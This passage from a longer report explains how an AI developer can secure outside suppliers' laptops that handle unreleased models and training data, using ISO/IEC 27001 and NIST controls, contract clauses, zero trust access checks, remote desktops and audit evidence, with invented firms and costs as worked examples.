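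The fifth requirement, a channel for outside reports, has no close match in ISO/IEC 27001. A.6.8 requires a way for personnel to report security events, but most of a supplier's staff are not the developer's personnel. Open Security Architecture pairs RA-5, NIST's control on vulnerability scanning, with A.5.7 on threat intelligence and A.8.8 on technical vulnerabilities, but neither ISO control requires a company to give outsiders a way to report. ISO/IEC 29147, a separate standard on vulnerability disclosure that NIST cites under RA-5, is a closer match.

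RA-5(11) is the best fit in SP 800-53. It requires a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, with clear permission for good-faith research. The organisation may ask for time to fix a flaw, but may not make its permission depend on the finder keeping quiet indefinitely. The enhancement is broader than the Code because anyone can use the channel, but narrower because it covers only vulnerabilities. A labeller who reports that a colleague is selling login details, for example, is reporting a security problem but not a software flaw. NIST says that a disclosure programme can be as simple as a monitored email address, while the Code requires the channel to be secure. The developer could meet both with an encrypted web form that accepts reports of any kind.

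### AC-20 and devices the organisation does not control

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the developer manages the security of a supplier's laptop mainly through the supplier. It agrees device rules with the supplier under A.5.20 and checks under A.5.22 whether the supplier follows them. NIST SP 800-53 adds a control for the device itself, AC-20, which covers external systems. Open Security Architecture maps AC-20 to five ISO controls, including those on information transfer and off-site assets, but not to A.5.20 or A.5.22.

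AC-20 lets an organisation either allow external systems or prohibit chosen types of them. If it allows them, it can set terms and conditions, rely on controls that the owner says are in place, or do both. These must be "consistent with the trust relationships established with other organizations". As examples of prohibitions, NIST gives a rule to "prohibit the use of any external system that is not organizationally owned" and a narrower one that covers only personal devices. The rules can differ between groups, so the developer could accept the evaluation firm's company laptops, forbid the evaluators to use their own, and let the labellers use their own laptops for the web page.

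Any terms must state at least which applications people may reach from the external system and the most sensitive category of information they may handle on it. For the labellers, these could be the labelling page and training data. For the evaluators, they could be the test interface and the unreleased model's answers, but not its weights.

Three of the enhancements matter most for laptops:

- **AC-20(1)** allows people to use an external system only after the organisation has verified its controls or holds an approved agreement with the organisation that hosts it. The word "or" weakens the rule considerably, because a signed agreement is enough even if nobody has looked at a single laptop.
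- **AC-20(3)** restricts the use of devices that the organisation does not own. One of NIST's suggestions is virtualisation, which keeps the processing and storage on the organisation's servers while the laptop only shows the screen. NIST also advises taking legal advice about personal devices, including on whether the organisation could examine one after an incident.
- **AC-20(4)** prohibits chosen kinds of online storage, which would stop a labeller from saving training data to a personal cloud account.

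One of AC-20's two exceptions covers devices that reach only an organisation's public interfaces, so the control does not apply to a member of the public using the developer's chatbot. The labellers' page requires a login and carries training data, so it should not count as a public interface.

The other exception is more troublesome. If two organisations already have an agreement to exchange information, they may not need explicit terms, and the other organisation's systems may not count as external. A developer could use this to leave the evaluation firm's 20 laptops out of AC-20 because the two firms have a confidentiality agreement. If a contract defines an unmanaged device as any external system under AC-20, the exception could also take the supplier's devices out of that definition. The contract should therefore state that the supplier's devices are external regardless of other agreements.

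### Flow-down to subcontractors

A supplier may have suppliers of its own. Suppose 150 of the 400 labellers work for a staffing agency that the labelling firm uses. The developer has no contract with the agency, so if its contract with the labelling firm covers only that firm's own workers, it would leave out 150 laptops.

The usual remedy is flow-down, in which the developer's contract obliges the labelling firm to put the same requirements into its contract with the agency, which must do the same with any subcontractor it uses. NIST recommends this in SP 800-161, Revision 1, its guide to managing cybersecurity risks in supply chains. The guide takes controls from SP 800-53 and adds advice on applying them to suppliers. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-161 R1* (2026) reproduces the advice, which for AC-20 and many other controls is that an organisation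 should have its main contractors apply the control and "flow down this requirement to relevant sub-tier contractors".

Several pieces of this advice apply directly to shared devices:

- **AC-2:** a contractor's account must not last longer than the contract.
- **AC-17:** only vetted people should have remote access, and agreements should define the conditions, such as multi-factor authentication or limits on hours and locations.
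- **AC-20:** an organisation can watch its own systems continuously but may receive information from a supplier only as needed, so the agreement should set out what the supplier will share. The organisation should also monitor and audit access from the supplier's systems.

The contract has to flow down a control's values along with the control, or the parties may apply it differently. If the developer's contract requires only SI-2, the labelling firm might choose a 14-day deadline for updates and the agency a 60-day one, and both would still have passed the requirement on.

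Reporting deadlines are a problem even when they match, because they add up. If the agency has 24 hours to tell the labelling firm about an infected laptop, and the firm has 24 hours to tell the developer, the news can take 48 hours to reach the developer. With another subcontractor below the agency, it can take 72 hours. Having every subcontractor report directly to the developer avoids the added delay, though labelling firms may not want a client to know whom they use.

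SP 800-53 is stricter here. CA-3(7) requires an organisation to identify the other systems its partners exchange information with, and to stop those exchanges if it cannot verify the controls there. For the developer, this could mean cutting off the agency's 150 workers until somebody has checked their laptops. That gives the labelling firm a strong incentive to bring its subcontractors into compliance, but the developer would lose more than a third of its labellers in the meantime.

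ISO/IEC 27001 control A.5.21 covers the technology supply chain in one sentence. ISO/IEC 27036, a separate standard on supplier relationships, gives more detail in four parts: an overview, requirements for managing the relationship, guidance on supply chains for hardware, software and services, and guidance on cloud services. Its main addition is to cover the whole relationship, from planning and choosing a supplier to the end of the contract. This helps because the end is easy to neglect, and a supplier may still have working accounts and data on its laptops at that point. The standard doesn't list laptop settings, so the developer would still have to write those itself.

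### SP 800-171 as a ready-made set

A developer that doesn't want to choose controls one by one can ask a supplier to meet SP 800-171, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024). NIST started with the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and removed controls that were the government's responsibility, did not bear directly on confidentiality, were adequately covered by other controls or did not apply. The resulting requirements are grouped into 17 families.

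For laptops, the set improves on SP 800-53 in two places. Its requirement on external systems, 03.01.20, replaces the "or" of AC-20(1) with "and", so an organisation must both verify the security of an external system and keep an agreement with its host. Its requirement on mobile devices, 03.01.18, includes encryption and comes with the remark that "Some organizations may consider notebook computers to be mobile devices." This remark makes it much easier for a contract to define laptops as mobile devices, though it does not settle whether they are. The set also keeps the alert for failed logging from AU-5, which has no match in ISO/IEC 27001.

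The current version of NIST SP 800-171 is Revision 3, which replaced the 2020 Revision 2 in May 2024. However, a supplier's contract determines which revision applies to it. The Defense Department based its CMMC programme on Revision 2, so a supplier with defence work may have prepared its evidence for that version. Revision 3 is the better choice for a new private contract unless the supplier already has evidence for Revision 2.

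Meeting SP 800-171 does not by itself protect model weights, because its requirements apply only to the parts of a system that handle controlled unclassified information or protect the parts that do. An evaluator could meet every requirement for a government client and still keep the developer's model on separate, poorly protected laptops. SP 800-171 recommends this kind of separation, because a company that isolates its government information can limit the requirements to that part of its systems.

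Private companies may use the SP 800-171 requirements voluntarily, so a contract can extend them with one definition: "In SP 800-171, read 'CUI' as the Developer's unreleased models, their outputs and all training data." The developer should also fill in the values that the requirements leave blank, since otherwise the supplier has to do so.

The set is designed to keep information secret, not to prevent tampering with training data, which may be the greater danger at a labelling firm. It also lacks SC-7(10), the control on data leaks that the developer had to add to the moderate baseline.

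SP 800-171 suits the evaluation firm, which has 20 company laptops, quite well, but it is a poor fit for the labelling firm. The workers' personal laptops are external systems for that firm too, so it would have to prohibit them unless it had specifically authorised and verified them. It would also have to keep an agreement with the "organizational entities" that host them, a term that hardly fits a student labelling data on a personal laptop. A short list of clauses is more realistic for the labelling firm.

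### Clauses for the labelling firm

Published rules for outside devices can be very brief. Tarleton State University's *AC-20* sets out how the Texas university applies the control. The university's security chief or a delegate must approve outside systems before those systems handle university data. Personal devices that connect to the university's network or email must have current updates and a password or another form of authentication. The excerpted rules on personal devices set no deadline for updates and do not mention encryption. These rules may be enough for reading university email, but a developer would want stricter ones for devices that handle unreleased training data.

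The invented developer might use the following clauses, in which the Firm is the labelling firm. The time limits are examples.

| Subject | Clause | Control behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | These terms cover every device from which a worker opens the labelling page, whoever owns it. | AC-20 |
| Data | Workers use the data only within the labelling page and do not save it to a device or to online storage. | AC-20(3) and AC-20(4) |
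| Settings | Each device has disk encryption, malware protection and a screen lock, and receives security updates within 14 days of their release. | A.8.1; SC-28(1), SI-3, AC-11 and SI-2 |
| Checks | The Firm checks these settings before a device's first use and every three months. It does not look at personal files. | AC-20(1) |
| Accounts | Each worker has a personal account with multi-factor authentication and does not share it. | A.8.5; IA-8 and AC-2(9) |
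| Departures | The Firm tells the Developer within one working day when a worker leaves or changes jobs. | PS-7 |
| Incidents | The Firm reports a lost device, a suspected infection or a stolen login within 24 hours. | A.5.20; SA-9 |
| Evidence | Every three months, the Firm reports how many devices it checked, how many failed and how long the repairs took. | A.5.22; SA-9 |
| Subcontractors | The Firm puts these terms, with the same values, into its contract with every subcontractor whose workers open the page. Subcontractors report incidents to the Developer directly. | A.5.21; SP 800-161 on AC-20 |
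| Remedy | The Developer may block any device or account that does not meet these terms. | SA-9 |

Some contract clauses are stricter than the controls they map to. For example, IA-8 requires the developer to identify outside users but does not require multi-factor authentication. This is normal, since a control only establishes what a clause covers, and the contract sets how strict the requirement is.

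The clause on data is probably the most useful, because a thief who steals a laptop with no training data on it gets none of that data. Both this clause and virtualisation are less effective against malware, which can record the screen while the labeller works.

The checks cost the most. Checking 400 laptops four times a year, at ten minutes per check, takes about 267 hours, not counting checks for new workers. The Firm will want the developer to pay for this, directly or through higher prices. The limit on personal files also matters, given the lawsuit over Mercor's alleged monitoring, and workers are more likely to accept a check if they know what it covers.

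The contract should also specify what proof the developer accepts. NIST mentions independent assessments and attestations as ways to verify an external system under AC-20(1), with the choice depending on how much confidence the organisation needs. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate might be reasonable proof for the evaluation firm if its scope includes the 20 laptops. For the labelling firm, a certificate that covers only its head office would provide almost no evidence about 400 laptops in people's homes, and the developer would do better to ask for the records of the checks.

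## Enforcing device rules across organisational boundaries

A contract can require the evaluation firm to install updates within 7 days, but it does not stop an outdated laptop from connecting after that deadline. To block such laptops, the developer's systems need current information about each laptop when someone requests access. They can easily get this information for the 2,000 laptops the developer manages, but not for the other 420.

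### The access decision in a zero trust design

In a zero trust design, a device earns no trust by being in the office or belonging to the company. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which NIST numbers SP 800-207, divides the access decision among three components. Suppose an evaluator wants to open the test page for the unreleased model:

1. The request arrives at a **policy enforcement point**, a gateway in front of the page that nobody can bypass.
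2. The gateway forwards it to a **policy administrator**, which sets up and closes connections and passes the request on for a decision.
3. A **policy engine** applies the developer's rules. It compares the user's identity and the laptop's posture with what the page requires, and takes account of recent reports of attacks.
4. The engine allows, limits or refuses access, and the administrator instructs the gateway accordingly. A limited user might be able to read files but not change them.

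Each access decision covers one session with one resource, so permission to open the test page does not extend to the code repository. Checks should continue during the session, and the administrator can require a new login or end the connection. Nothing is checked again after it passes the gateway, so the gateway should be directly in front of the model, not at the edge of the whole network.

Rose and colleagues distinguish rules that require every condition from rules that add up a score. Suppose a confirmed identity is worth 40 points, and encryption, current patches and EDR are worth 20 each. If access requires 75 points, a laptop that lacks only EDR scores 80 and gets in. A rule that requires every condition would keep it out, and is the better choice for protecting an unreleased model.

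The engine can also consider past behaviour. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly requests more than 100. Checking for such changes can expose an intruder who has a valid login and a laptop that passes its security checks. It works less well for evaluators, whose automated tests may send a few questions one day and thousands the next.

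Anyone who can change the engine's rules can let in any device, so the developer needs to log those changes and have someone review them.

Companies do not have to design all this from scratch. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35, 2025) describes 19 example systems built from commercial products. NIST and 24 industry partners spent four years on them, according to Cyber Security News. One example combines Microsoft's device management service, Intune, with Forescout software that continuously finds and assesses devices. This could help with a supplier's laptop in the developer's office, but probably not with one that a labeller uses at home.

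For devices that belong to outsiders, the developer can choose among four arrangements, which differ mainly in who checks the device:

| Arrangement | Who checks the device | How often | ISO/IEC 27001 controls | SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lent device | Developer | When the device reports in, and at each new session | A.8.1, A.7.9 | AC-19, IA-3, SI-4(23) |
| Enrolled device | Developer, as far as the owner agrees | When the device reports in, and at each new session | A.8.1, A.5.20 | AC-20(1), AC-20(3) |
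| Accepted statement | Supplier | At intervals the supplier sets; the developer reads the result at login | A.5.20, A.5.22 | AC-20(1), SA-9 |
| Remote desktop | Developer checks the remote computer, and little on the device itself | Continuously for the remote computer; at each connection for the device | A.6.7, A.8.12 | AC-17, AC-20(3), SC-7(10) |

### Lending a managed device

The developer buys a laptop, enrols it in its management system, installs EDR and a cryptographic key that identifies the laptop, and then sends it to the evaluator. An agent, a small program on the laptop, passes each access request to the developer's system, which checks encryption, patches, approved software and EDR before the gateway opens a connection. Devices without the agent cannot connect. Rose and colleagues recommend this design for organisations that manage their devices well and do not want people to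 use their own devices.

The developer gets the same information as it does for an employee's laptop. If the evaluator leaves the laptop in a drawer for a month, it will miss some updates, and the system can refuse the laptop access until it has installed them.

Most failures come from the people who use and manage the device. The evaluator works for another company, which may be slow to report a loss or return the laptop when the contract ends. If the laptop is awkward to use, evaluators may copy their notes to their own machines, which the developer cannot monitor. Lending laptops also scales badly for an evaluation firm with many clients. If five developers each lent a laptop to each of the firm's 20 evaluators, the firm would have 100 laptops.

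### Enrolling the outsider's device

Enrolling a laptop that the worker or the supplier owns saves the developer the cost of the hardware. The worker installs the developer's management software, and the developer then sets rules and checks the laptop's security posture much as it would on its own machines. When the contract ends, the developer can "retire" the laptop in Intune, which removes the developer's data and ends its control.

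The software may not let a developer manage a laptop used by a supplier's worker who signs in as a guest. Microsoft's *Authentication and Conditional Access for External ID* explains that only a user's home organisation can manage the user's device, and that a guest cannot register an unmanaged laptop with the organisation they are visiting. The developer would presumably have to give the worker one of its own accounts, as it does for employees. If the supplier already manages the laptop, the two administrators' settings may also conflict.

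Personal laptops raise the privacy objections behind the Mercor lawsuit, and their owners usually have full administrative rights. An owner who removes the management software loses access, which does not harm the developer. Malware with the same rights is more dangerous because it could leave the software in place and falsify its reports.

A less intrusive version puts only the approved applications in a sealed compartment on the laptop. The gateway accepts requests from that compartment and refuses them from every other program on the machine. The developer manages the compartment and leaves personal files alone. Rose and colleagues think this may protect the applications from an infected laptop, but the developer has to keep every compartment secure and may see little of the rest of the machine.

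### Accepting the supplier's statement

If the evaluation firm already manages its 20 laptops, the developer can let the firm check them and rely on the result. Microsoft Entra ID, a service that many companies use for logins, can pass this result between organisations automatically. Each organisation has its own directory of users and devices, which Microsoft calls a tenant, and the result travels as a "device claim". When an evaluator logs in to the developer's test page:

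1. Entra checks that the evaluation firm lets this user visit the developer's systems, and that the developer admits the user.
2. It checks whether the developer has chosen to trust the firm's device claims.
3. If so, it looks in the evaluator's login session for a claim that the laptop complies with the firm's rules.
4. If there is no claim, it has the firm's tenant check the device. The evaluator gets in if the laptop passes.

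According to Microsoft's *Overview* of cross-tenant access, organisations do not trust each other's claims about devices by default. The developer can turn on trust for the evaluation firm alone if it has a paid Entra ID P1 licence, and the system logs any change to the setting. If the developer requires compliant devices without turning on trust, it locks out every guest. Microsoft therefore advises against requiring managed devices from outsiders unless the organisation is willing to trust these claims.

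The claim means that the laptop meets the supplier's rules, which may be weaker than the developer's. The supplier may even have no rules, because Intune by default counts a device with no assigned compliance policy as compliant, according to Microsoft. A laptop that stops reporting keeps its status for 30 days by default, which the supplier can extend to 120, so the evaluation firm could truthfully report a laptop as compliant four weeks after last hearing from it. An administrator can also give a failing laptop a grace period before it is blocked, as Microsoft's *Configure actions for noncompliant devices in Intune* explains.

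The developer should therefore agree on the settings behind the word "compliant", for example:

- **Devices without a policy** count as non-compliant. Tenable's *4.1 (L2) Ensure devices without a compliance policy are marked 'not compliant'* recommends this setting and gives the steps for changing it.
- **The status expires** after one day without a report. A laptop that was off all weekend would have to report in on Monday before its user could start work, which is a small price.
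- **Missing EDR or encryption** leads to a block at once, with no grace period.
- **The policy itself** goes to the developer, which hears of any change before it takes effect.

The evaluation firm could also label the 20 laptops it uses for this client, and the developer could then refuse the firm's other devices. But the firm assigns the label as well, so the developer is still relying on the firm's word.

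### Changes after login

A claim describes the laptop at login, and an evaluator may stay logged in all day. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define messages with which one organisation can tell another about changes that happen in the meantime. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that publishes standards for online identity, approved the final version in September 2025, as Tulshibagwale (2025) reported in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*

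One of these messages is the "device compliance change". The evaluation firm's system identifies the laptop and gives its previous and current status, each of which must be either "compliant" or "not-compliant". The developer's system can then end the session or limit what the user may do. The profile lets the sender define compliance and makes giving a reason optional, so a laptop that has lost its EDR and one whose screen lock activates a minute too late can produce identical messages.

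A draft companion document, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), would make the reason compulsory. However, a product can conform by supporting any one of three uses, only one of which is device compliance. A developer that wants these messages therefore has to ask both its own software vendor and the supplier's for the device compliance event by name.

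The message also depends on someone noticing the change. If a laptop reports to the evaluation firm every eight hours and malware switches off its EDR just after the 9 a.m. report, the firm may not find out until 5 p.m., and the developer can't hear about it sooner. If the malware also blocks the reports, the status stays the same until it expires, and no message goes out.

### Reports that hardware signs

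Remote attestation gives the developer some evidence that does not depend on the supplier's word. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the method. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the document as an overview, not as a standard that products have to follow.

The laptop builds a report on its software as it starts. Code that nobody can alter takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next program before running it, and that program takes a fingerprint of the operating system. A security chip such as a TPM can store the fingerprints and sign them with a key kept in the hardware. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with known good values, and the developer's access system uses the result to decide whether to grant access.

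When a developer checks an evaluation firm's laptops, it matters who runs the verifier. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the laptop sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and passes that result to the developer. If the evaluation firm runs the verifier, the developer still depends on the firm's judgement. In the background-check model, the laptop sends its evidence to the developer, which forwards it to a verifier it trusts and can therefore set the standard itself. This model is worse for privacy, because the evidence the developer receives can reveal a lot about the laptop and its user, including any outdated software that an attacker could exploit.

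Attestation is good at exposing a laptop that started with altered system software, but it can miss later changes. The laptop's state can change immediately after the chip signs the report, and the fingerprints in the report may be much older than the signature. The verifier can send a random number for the chip to include, but this proves only that the signature is new, so a laptop that started cleanly on Monday and was infected with malware on Wednesday might still pass on Friday. The malicious package in the TanStack attack, for example, could operate without changing the files that a start-up check measures.

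A TPM relies on other components to supply the laptop's fingerprints, so its report is only as reliable as those components. Someone with physical access to the laptop can attempt further attacks on the hardware, so Birkholz and colleagues note that an organisation may trust devices on its own premises more than devices that others own. A healthy report also doesn't show that the laptop belongs to the evaluation firm, because any sound machine from the same manufacturer could produce one. The developer therefore also needs a key specific to each of the 20 laptops, though these keys don't identify who is using them.

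According to Microsoft, a company can include a Windows attestation check in its Intune compliance rules, but not for Macs or Linux laptops. The developer would still receive only a device claim of "compliant", so it has to ask whether the supplier uses the check.

Attestation can also protect a model directly. Birkholz and colleagues describe a service that releases a machine learning model, or its decryption key, only to a device that has passed attestation. This is better suited to servers that run the model than to laptops, which in most cases should not hold the weights.

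### Keeping the data on a remote desktop

A remote desktop is one form of the virtualisation that NIST suggests under AC-20(3). The laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements to a computer that the developer controls, and receives a picture of the screen. The developer can patch and monitor the remote computer like any of its own. *The Role of VDI for CMMC* (2025), a US defence industry paper from ND-ISAC, recommends virtual desktop infrastructure (VDI), the usual term for a large set of remote desktops, for suppliers and remote staff. ND-ISAC adds that the laptop still needs its own security controls, because the method limits the damage from an infected device but doesn't prevent the infection.

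The developer should check the laptop when it connects, but these checks are limited. A web-based gateway with no agent on the device can inspect the device only while it is connected, and may not be able to monitor it continuously for malware or missing patches.

US defence contractors have a strong incentive to use remote desktops, because a laptop that only displays the remote screen can fall outside their CMMC assessment. For a Level 2 assessment, the Department of Defense sorts devices into five categories under 32 CFR 170.19, the federal regulation on assessment scope. One category, out-of-scope assets, includes a device with a remote-desktop client if it is configured so that it cannot process, store or transmit the protected government information beyond the keyboard, video and mouse signals.

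To meet this condition, the company has to switch off clipboard sharing, local printing and file transfer, since each would carry information to the laptop. CyberSheath, which sells CMMC services, reports that the department confirmed this reading in its updated FAQ, and that most remote desktops leave the laptop in scope. MAD Security, another such firm, points out that scope does not depend only on where information is permanently kept. For instance, a laptop that saves a screenshot has stored whatever was on the screen.

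The remote desktop itself stays in scope. If an outside service provider runs it and it handles the protected information, the Department of Defense includes the provider's environment in the assessment. The department has suspended the move to CMMC's second phase, planned for November 2026. These rules still matter because self-assessments and selected government assessments continue in the meantime, according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*.

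A developer could use the regulation's condition in its own contracts, but it should not assume that anything out of scope is safe, because three risks remain.

Malware on the laptop can record what the remote computer displays, and anyone with a phone can photograph it. Copying a large file this way is slow. If a screen shows 5,000 characters of text, a terabyte would fill 200 million screens, though an attacker who can run programs on the remote computer could speed this up by encoding the data as coloured dots. The slowness hardly protects small secrets, since one picture can hold a model's answer to a dangerous question.

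**Stolen sessions.** After a user logs in, their computer usually holds a token that proves they have done so, and anyone who copies the token may be able to use it elsewhere. CyberDefenders' *What Is CAEP (Continuous Access Evaluation)?* describes an attacker who steals a token at 09:00. The user reports it at 09:15 and the IT department disables the account at 09:20, but the attacker keeps reading email until 14:00 because most services accept a token until it expires. Tokens that expire within minutes would shorten the attacker's access, as would the OpenID profile's "session revoked" message if both sides support it.

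Malware on an evaluator's laptop can record keystrokes before the laptop encrypts them. A second login factor makes a recorded password less useful, but it doesn't protect the evaluator's questions to the model, which may be confidential. Malware can also type and click, so an intruder could use the evaluator's open session to query the unreleased model.

### An arrangement for each outside firm

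The prices in this table are invented, like the firms, and cover the first year. They assume €2,000 for a lent laptop with its software and support, €150 to enrol a device, and €600 for a remote desktop. Accepting a supplier's statement costs €10,000 in staff time, mostly to agree on the settings and test the connection. The last row is browser isolation, a cheaper kind of remote desktop at €120 a person. It runs only a web browser on the developer's side and sends the picture to the laptop. Rose and colleagues mention it as a way to make up for not seeing much of an outsider's device.

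| Arrangement | Evaluation firm, 20 laptops | Labelling firm, 400 laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Lent device | €40,000 | €800,000 |
| Enrolled device | €3,000 | €60,000 |
| Accepted statement | €10,000 | Not available, as nobody manages the laptops |
| Remote desktop | €12,000 | €240,000 |
| Isolated browser | €2,400 | €48,000 |

The developer should lend the evaluation firm the laptops. This costs €30,000 more than accepting the firm's statement, which is very little compared with the value of an unreleased model. The evaluators would use these laptops only for this work, so malware would have fewer ways in, and the developer would learn of a failed check directly. A remote desktop is cheaper, but the evaluators would connect from the firm's own laptops, where malware could take over an open session.

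The evaluators will probably object to the developer's monitoring software, so the developer should let their firm inspect the setting that keeps EDR from recording their tests. If the firm still refuses the software, the developer could accept, as a reasonable second choice, the firm's own statement under the stricter settings, backed by attestation that the developer verifies. The contract's rules for the firm's own laptops should stay in force either way, because the firm will probably write its reports on them.

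For the labelling firm, the isolated browser is the best value. Lending laptops would cost nearly 17 times as much, even though each labeller sees the data only one item at a time. Enrolment costs a little more than the browser, but it would put a client's management software on 400 personal machines, and some labellers would refuse or leave within weeks. The isolated browser needs no software on the laptop, works equally well for the staffing agency's 150 workers, and can block downloads and copying. The browser does not stop malware from taking screenshots or changing a labeller's ratings, so the developer still needs the laptop checks in the contract and has to screen the finished data for tampering.

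A large cloud provider will not have its administrators use a customer's laptops, so the developer has to accept the provider's statement about its own devices, normally an audit report that may be months old. The developer can limit what those administrators could reach by keeping the encryption keys itself and by using confidential computing while the model is running.

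## How ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 auditors check endpoints

Suppliers that won't let a customer check their devices usually offer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report instead. In both cases, the supplier proposes which parts of its business the audit should cover, and the auditor examines a sample from those parts.

### The rules for ISO auditors

Certification bodies have to follow standards themselves. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of management systems of every kind, including those for quality and the environment. Three other documents deal with information security:

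- **ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024** adds requirements for certification bodies, such as how competent auditors must be, how long an audit should take and what a certificate must contain. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), from the international association of accreditation bodies, gave certification bodies until 31 March 2026 to use this edition for all clients.
- **ISO/IEC 27007** gives guidelines for auditing an information security management system.
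- **ISO/IEC TS 27008** gives guidance on assessing the controls themselves. ISO's *Guidelines for the assessment of information security controls* (2019) includes technical examination and testing.

Of these three, only ISO/IEC 27006-1 sets requirements for the certification body. *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (Watkins, 2024) describes an annex that indicates which controls an auditor might check by testing a system or by visual inspection, and what evidence to expect. But the annex is only guidance, so an auditor could accept a spreadsheet about laptops without inspecting any of the laptops.

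### From scope to stage 2

The evaluation firm first proposes a scope, such as "testing of AI models at the London office", but it cannot ignore everything outside that scope. Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKAS, turns the 2024 rules into questions in its *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025). One is whether the client's risk assessment includes services that are only partly in scope, such as an outsourced business function. If the developer sought a certificate that covered its training data, it would therefore have to assess the risk from the labelling firm. The auditor would check that the developer had made this assessment, which is very different from checking the 400 laptops themselves.

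The firm also writes its Statement of Applicability, and the certificate must identify the version of that statement. A firm may design its own controls, so it can hold a certificate without applying any control from Annex A, but it must still compare its controls with Annex A and justify each exclusion. A customer therefore needs both the certificate and the statement to find out whether A.8.1 applies.

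In stage 1, the auditor mainly reads documents, including the firm's policies, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability. The auditor also checks whether the firm is ready for stage 2 and points out concerns that could become formal findings. For example, if the device policy doesn't mention laptops that evaluators take home, the firm can correct it before stage 2.

Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the firm will withhold any records as confidential. An evaluator's contracts with developers, for example, may forbid it to show anyone the records of laptops used to access unreleased models. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the firm properly without the withheld records. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the firm arranges access.

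In stage 2, the auditor examines what the firm does in practice, through interviews, observation and records. For laptops, the relevant aims listed by HKAS are to confirm that the firm follows its own policies and to determine whether the controls it declares are in place and "effective as a whole". One unencrypted laptop does not necessarily mean the control has failed.

The 2024 rules allow more remote auditing, and the audit report must state how far the auditor relied on it. An auditor on a video call can easily watch an administrator open the management console, but may never see the laptop an evaluator uses at home. Watkins also notes that the minimum audit time may be lower where many people do identical work. The labelling firm, with 400 people rating answers, might qualify. A shorter audit seems reasonable for checking how people work, but less so for checking their personal laptops,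 which may have little in common.

### Evidence for A.8.1

A.8.1 doesn't prescribe particular evidence, so auditors have some freedom in what they ask for. The most useful records are those they can compare with something else:

| Evidence | What to compare it with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Device policy and training records | The staff list | People who received a laptop before the policy |
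| Device inventory | The staff list and purchase records | An evaluator with no listed laptop |
| Export from the management console | The inventory | Laptops that are missing or have not reported for weeks |
| Encryption status | Several laptops, opened in front of the auditor | The console and the laptop disagree |
| Update and malware protection reports | The deadlines in the firm's policy | Updates that are repeatedly late |
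| Record of a lost laptop | The policy and the console's log of remote commands | Several days between the loss and the response |
| List of approved exceptions | The people who approved them | Exceptions with no end date |

Comparing the inventory with the console is especially important. If the developer's inventory lists 2,000 laptops but the console export contains only 1,940, a report that "100 per cent of devices are encrypted" leaves out 60 laptops, which may well be the ones with problems. The auditor should also watch an administrator produce the export, because someone could delete rows from a spreadsheet before handing it over.

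Barker's *How to Implement ISO 27001 Annex A 8.1 User Endpoint Devices* recommends that management software enforce encryption before a laptop leaves the IT department, and back up the recovery keys first. An auditor can check both in the software's console. The recommendation goes beyond the single sentence in A.8.1, so a firm could justify another approach, but it would need a good argument for leaving laptops that hold a client's secrets unencrypted.

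An auditor can use the record of a lost laptop to see how several security measures worked together. Suppose an evaluator leaves a laptop on a train on Friday evening and reports the loss on Monday morning. The auditor can check whether the disk was encrypted when the laptop last reported its status, when the firm sent the command to wipe it, and whether the laptop received that command. If the firm has never lost a laptop, the auditor can ask a few employees whom they would call if they lost one.

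### Major and minor findings

Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. A major one affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, according to the ISO/IEC 17021-1 definition that the EU's railway agency reproduces in ERA's *Major nonconformity*. Several minor ones about the same requirement can also add up to a major one if they reveal a systemic failure. The following grades are illustrative, and an auditor might disagree with some of them:

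| Finding at the evaluation firm | Likely grade |
|---|---|
| One of the 20 laptops lacks encryption, and the firm's own check missed it | Minor |
| An employee reported a lost laptop two days later than the policy allows | Minor |
| The policy requires encryption, but nobody checks it and 6 of the 20 laptops lack it | Major |
| The inventory, the updates and the lost-laptop procedure each have a small fault | Possibly major together |

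For each finding, the auditor must state the evidence and the requirement breached, but must not suggest the cause or the solution. The firm has to work those out, so auditors don't later judge their own advice.

### The certificate and the years after it

*Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021), a Philippine accreditation checklist, requires that someone who did not take part in the audit decide whether to issue the certificate. The certification body must first verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformities, but it only has to accept the firm's plan for correcting minor ones. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

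A firm can receive its certificate while one of its laptops is still unencrypted, provided it has an acceptable plan to encrypt it. The certificate doesn't list open minor findings, but the developer can ask the firm for them.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third. The first surveillance audit takes place within 12 months of the certification decision. Surveillance audits cover earlier findings, changes to the Statement of Applicability, and the controls scheduled for that visit in the audit programme. An auditor might therefore examine laptops closely one year and only briefly the next.

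The firm must tell the certification body without delay about major changes, such as new sites. Customers can also complain to the certification body, and HKAS's checklist lists a complaint as a possible sign of nonconformity. If the developer finds evaluators using unmanaged laptops within the certified scope, it can complain, and the certification body may then audit the firm at short notice. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate of a firm that persistently fails the requirements or refuses surveillance audits.

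### Device criteria in SOC 2

The AICPA criteria behind a SOC 2 report are called the trust services criteria, and Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists 61 of them. The 33 whose numbers begin with CC, for "common criteria", cover security, and these bear most directly on devices:

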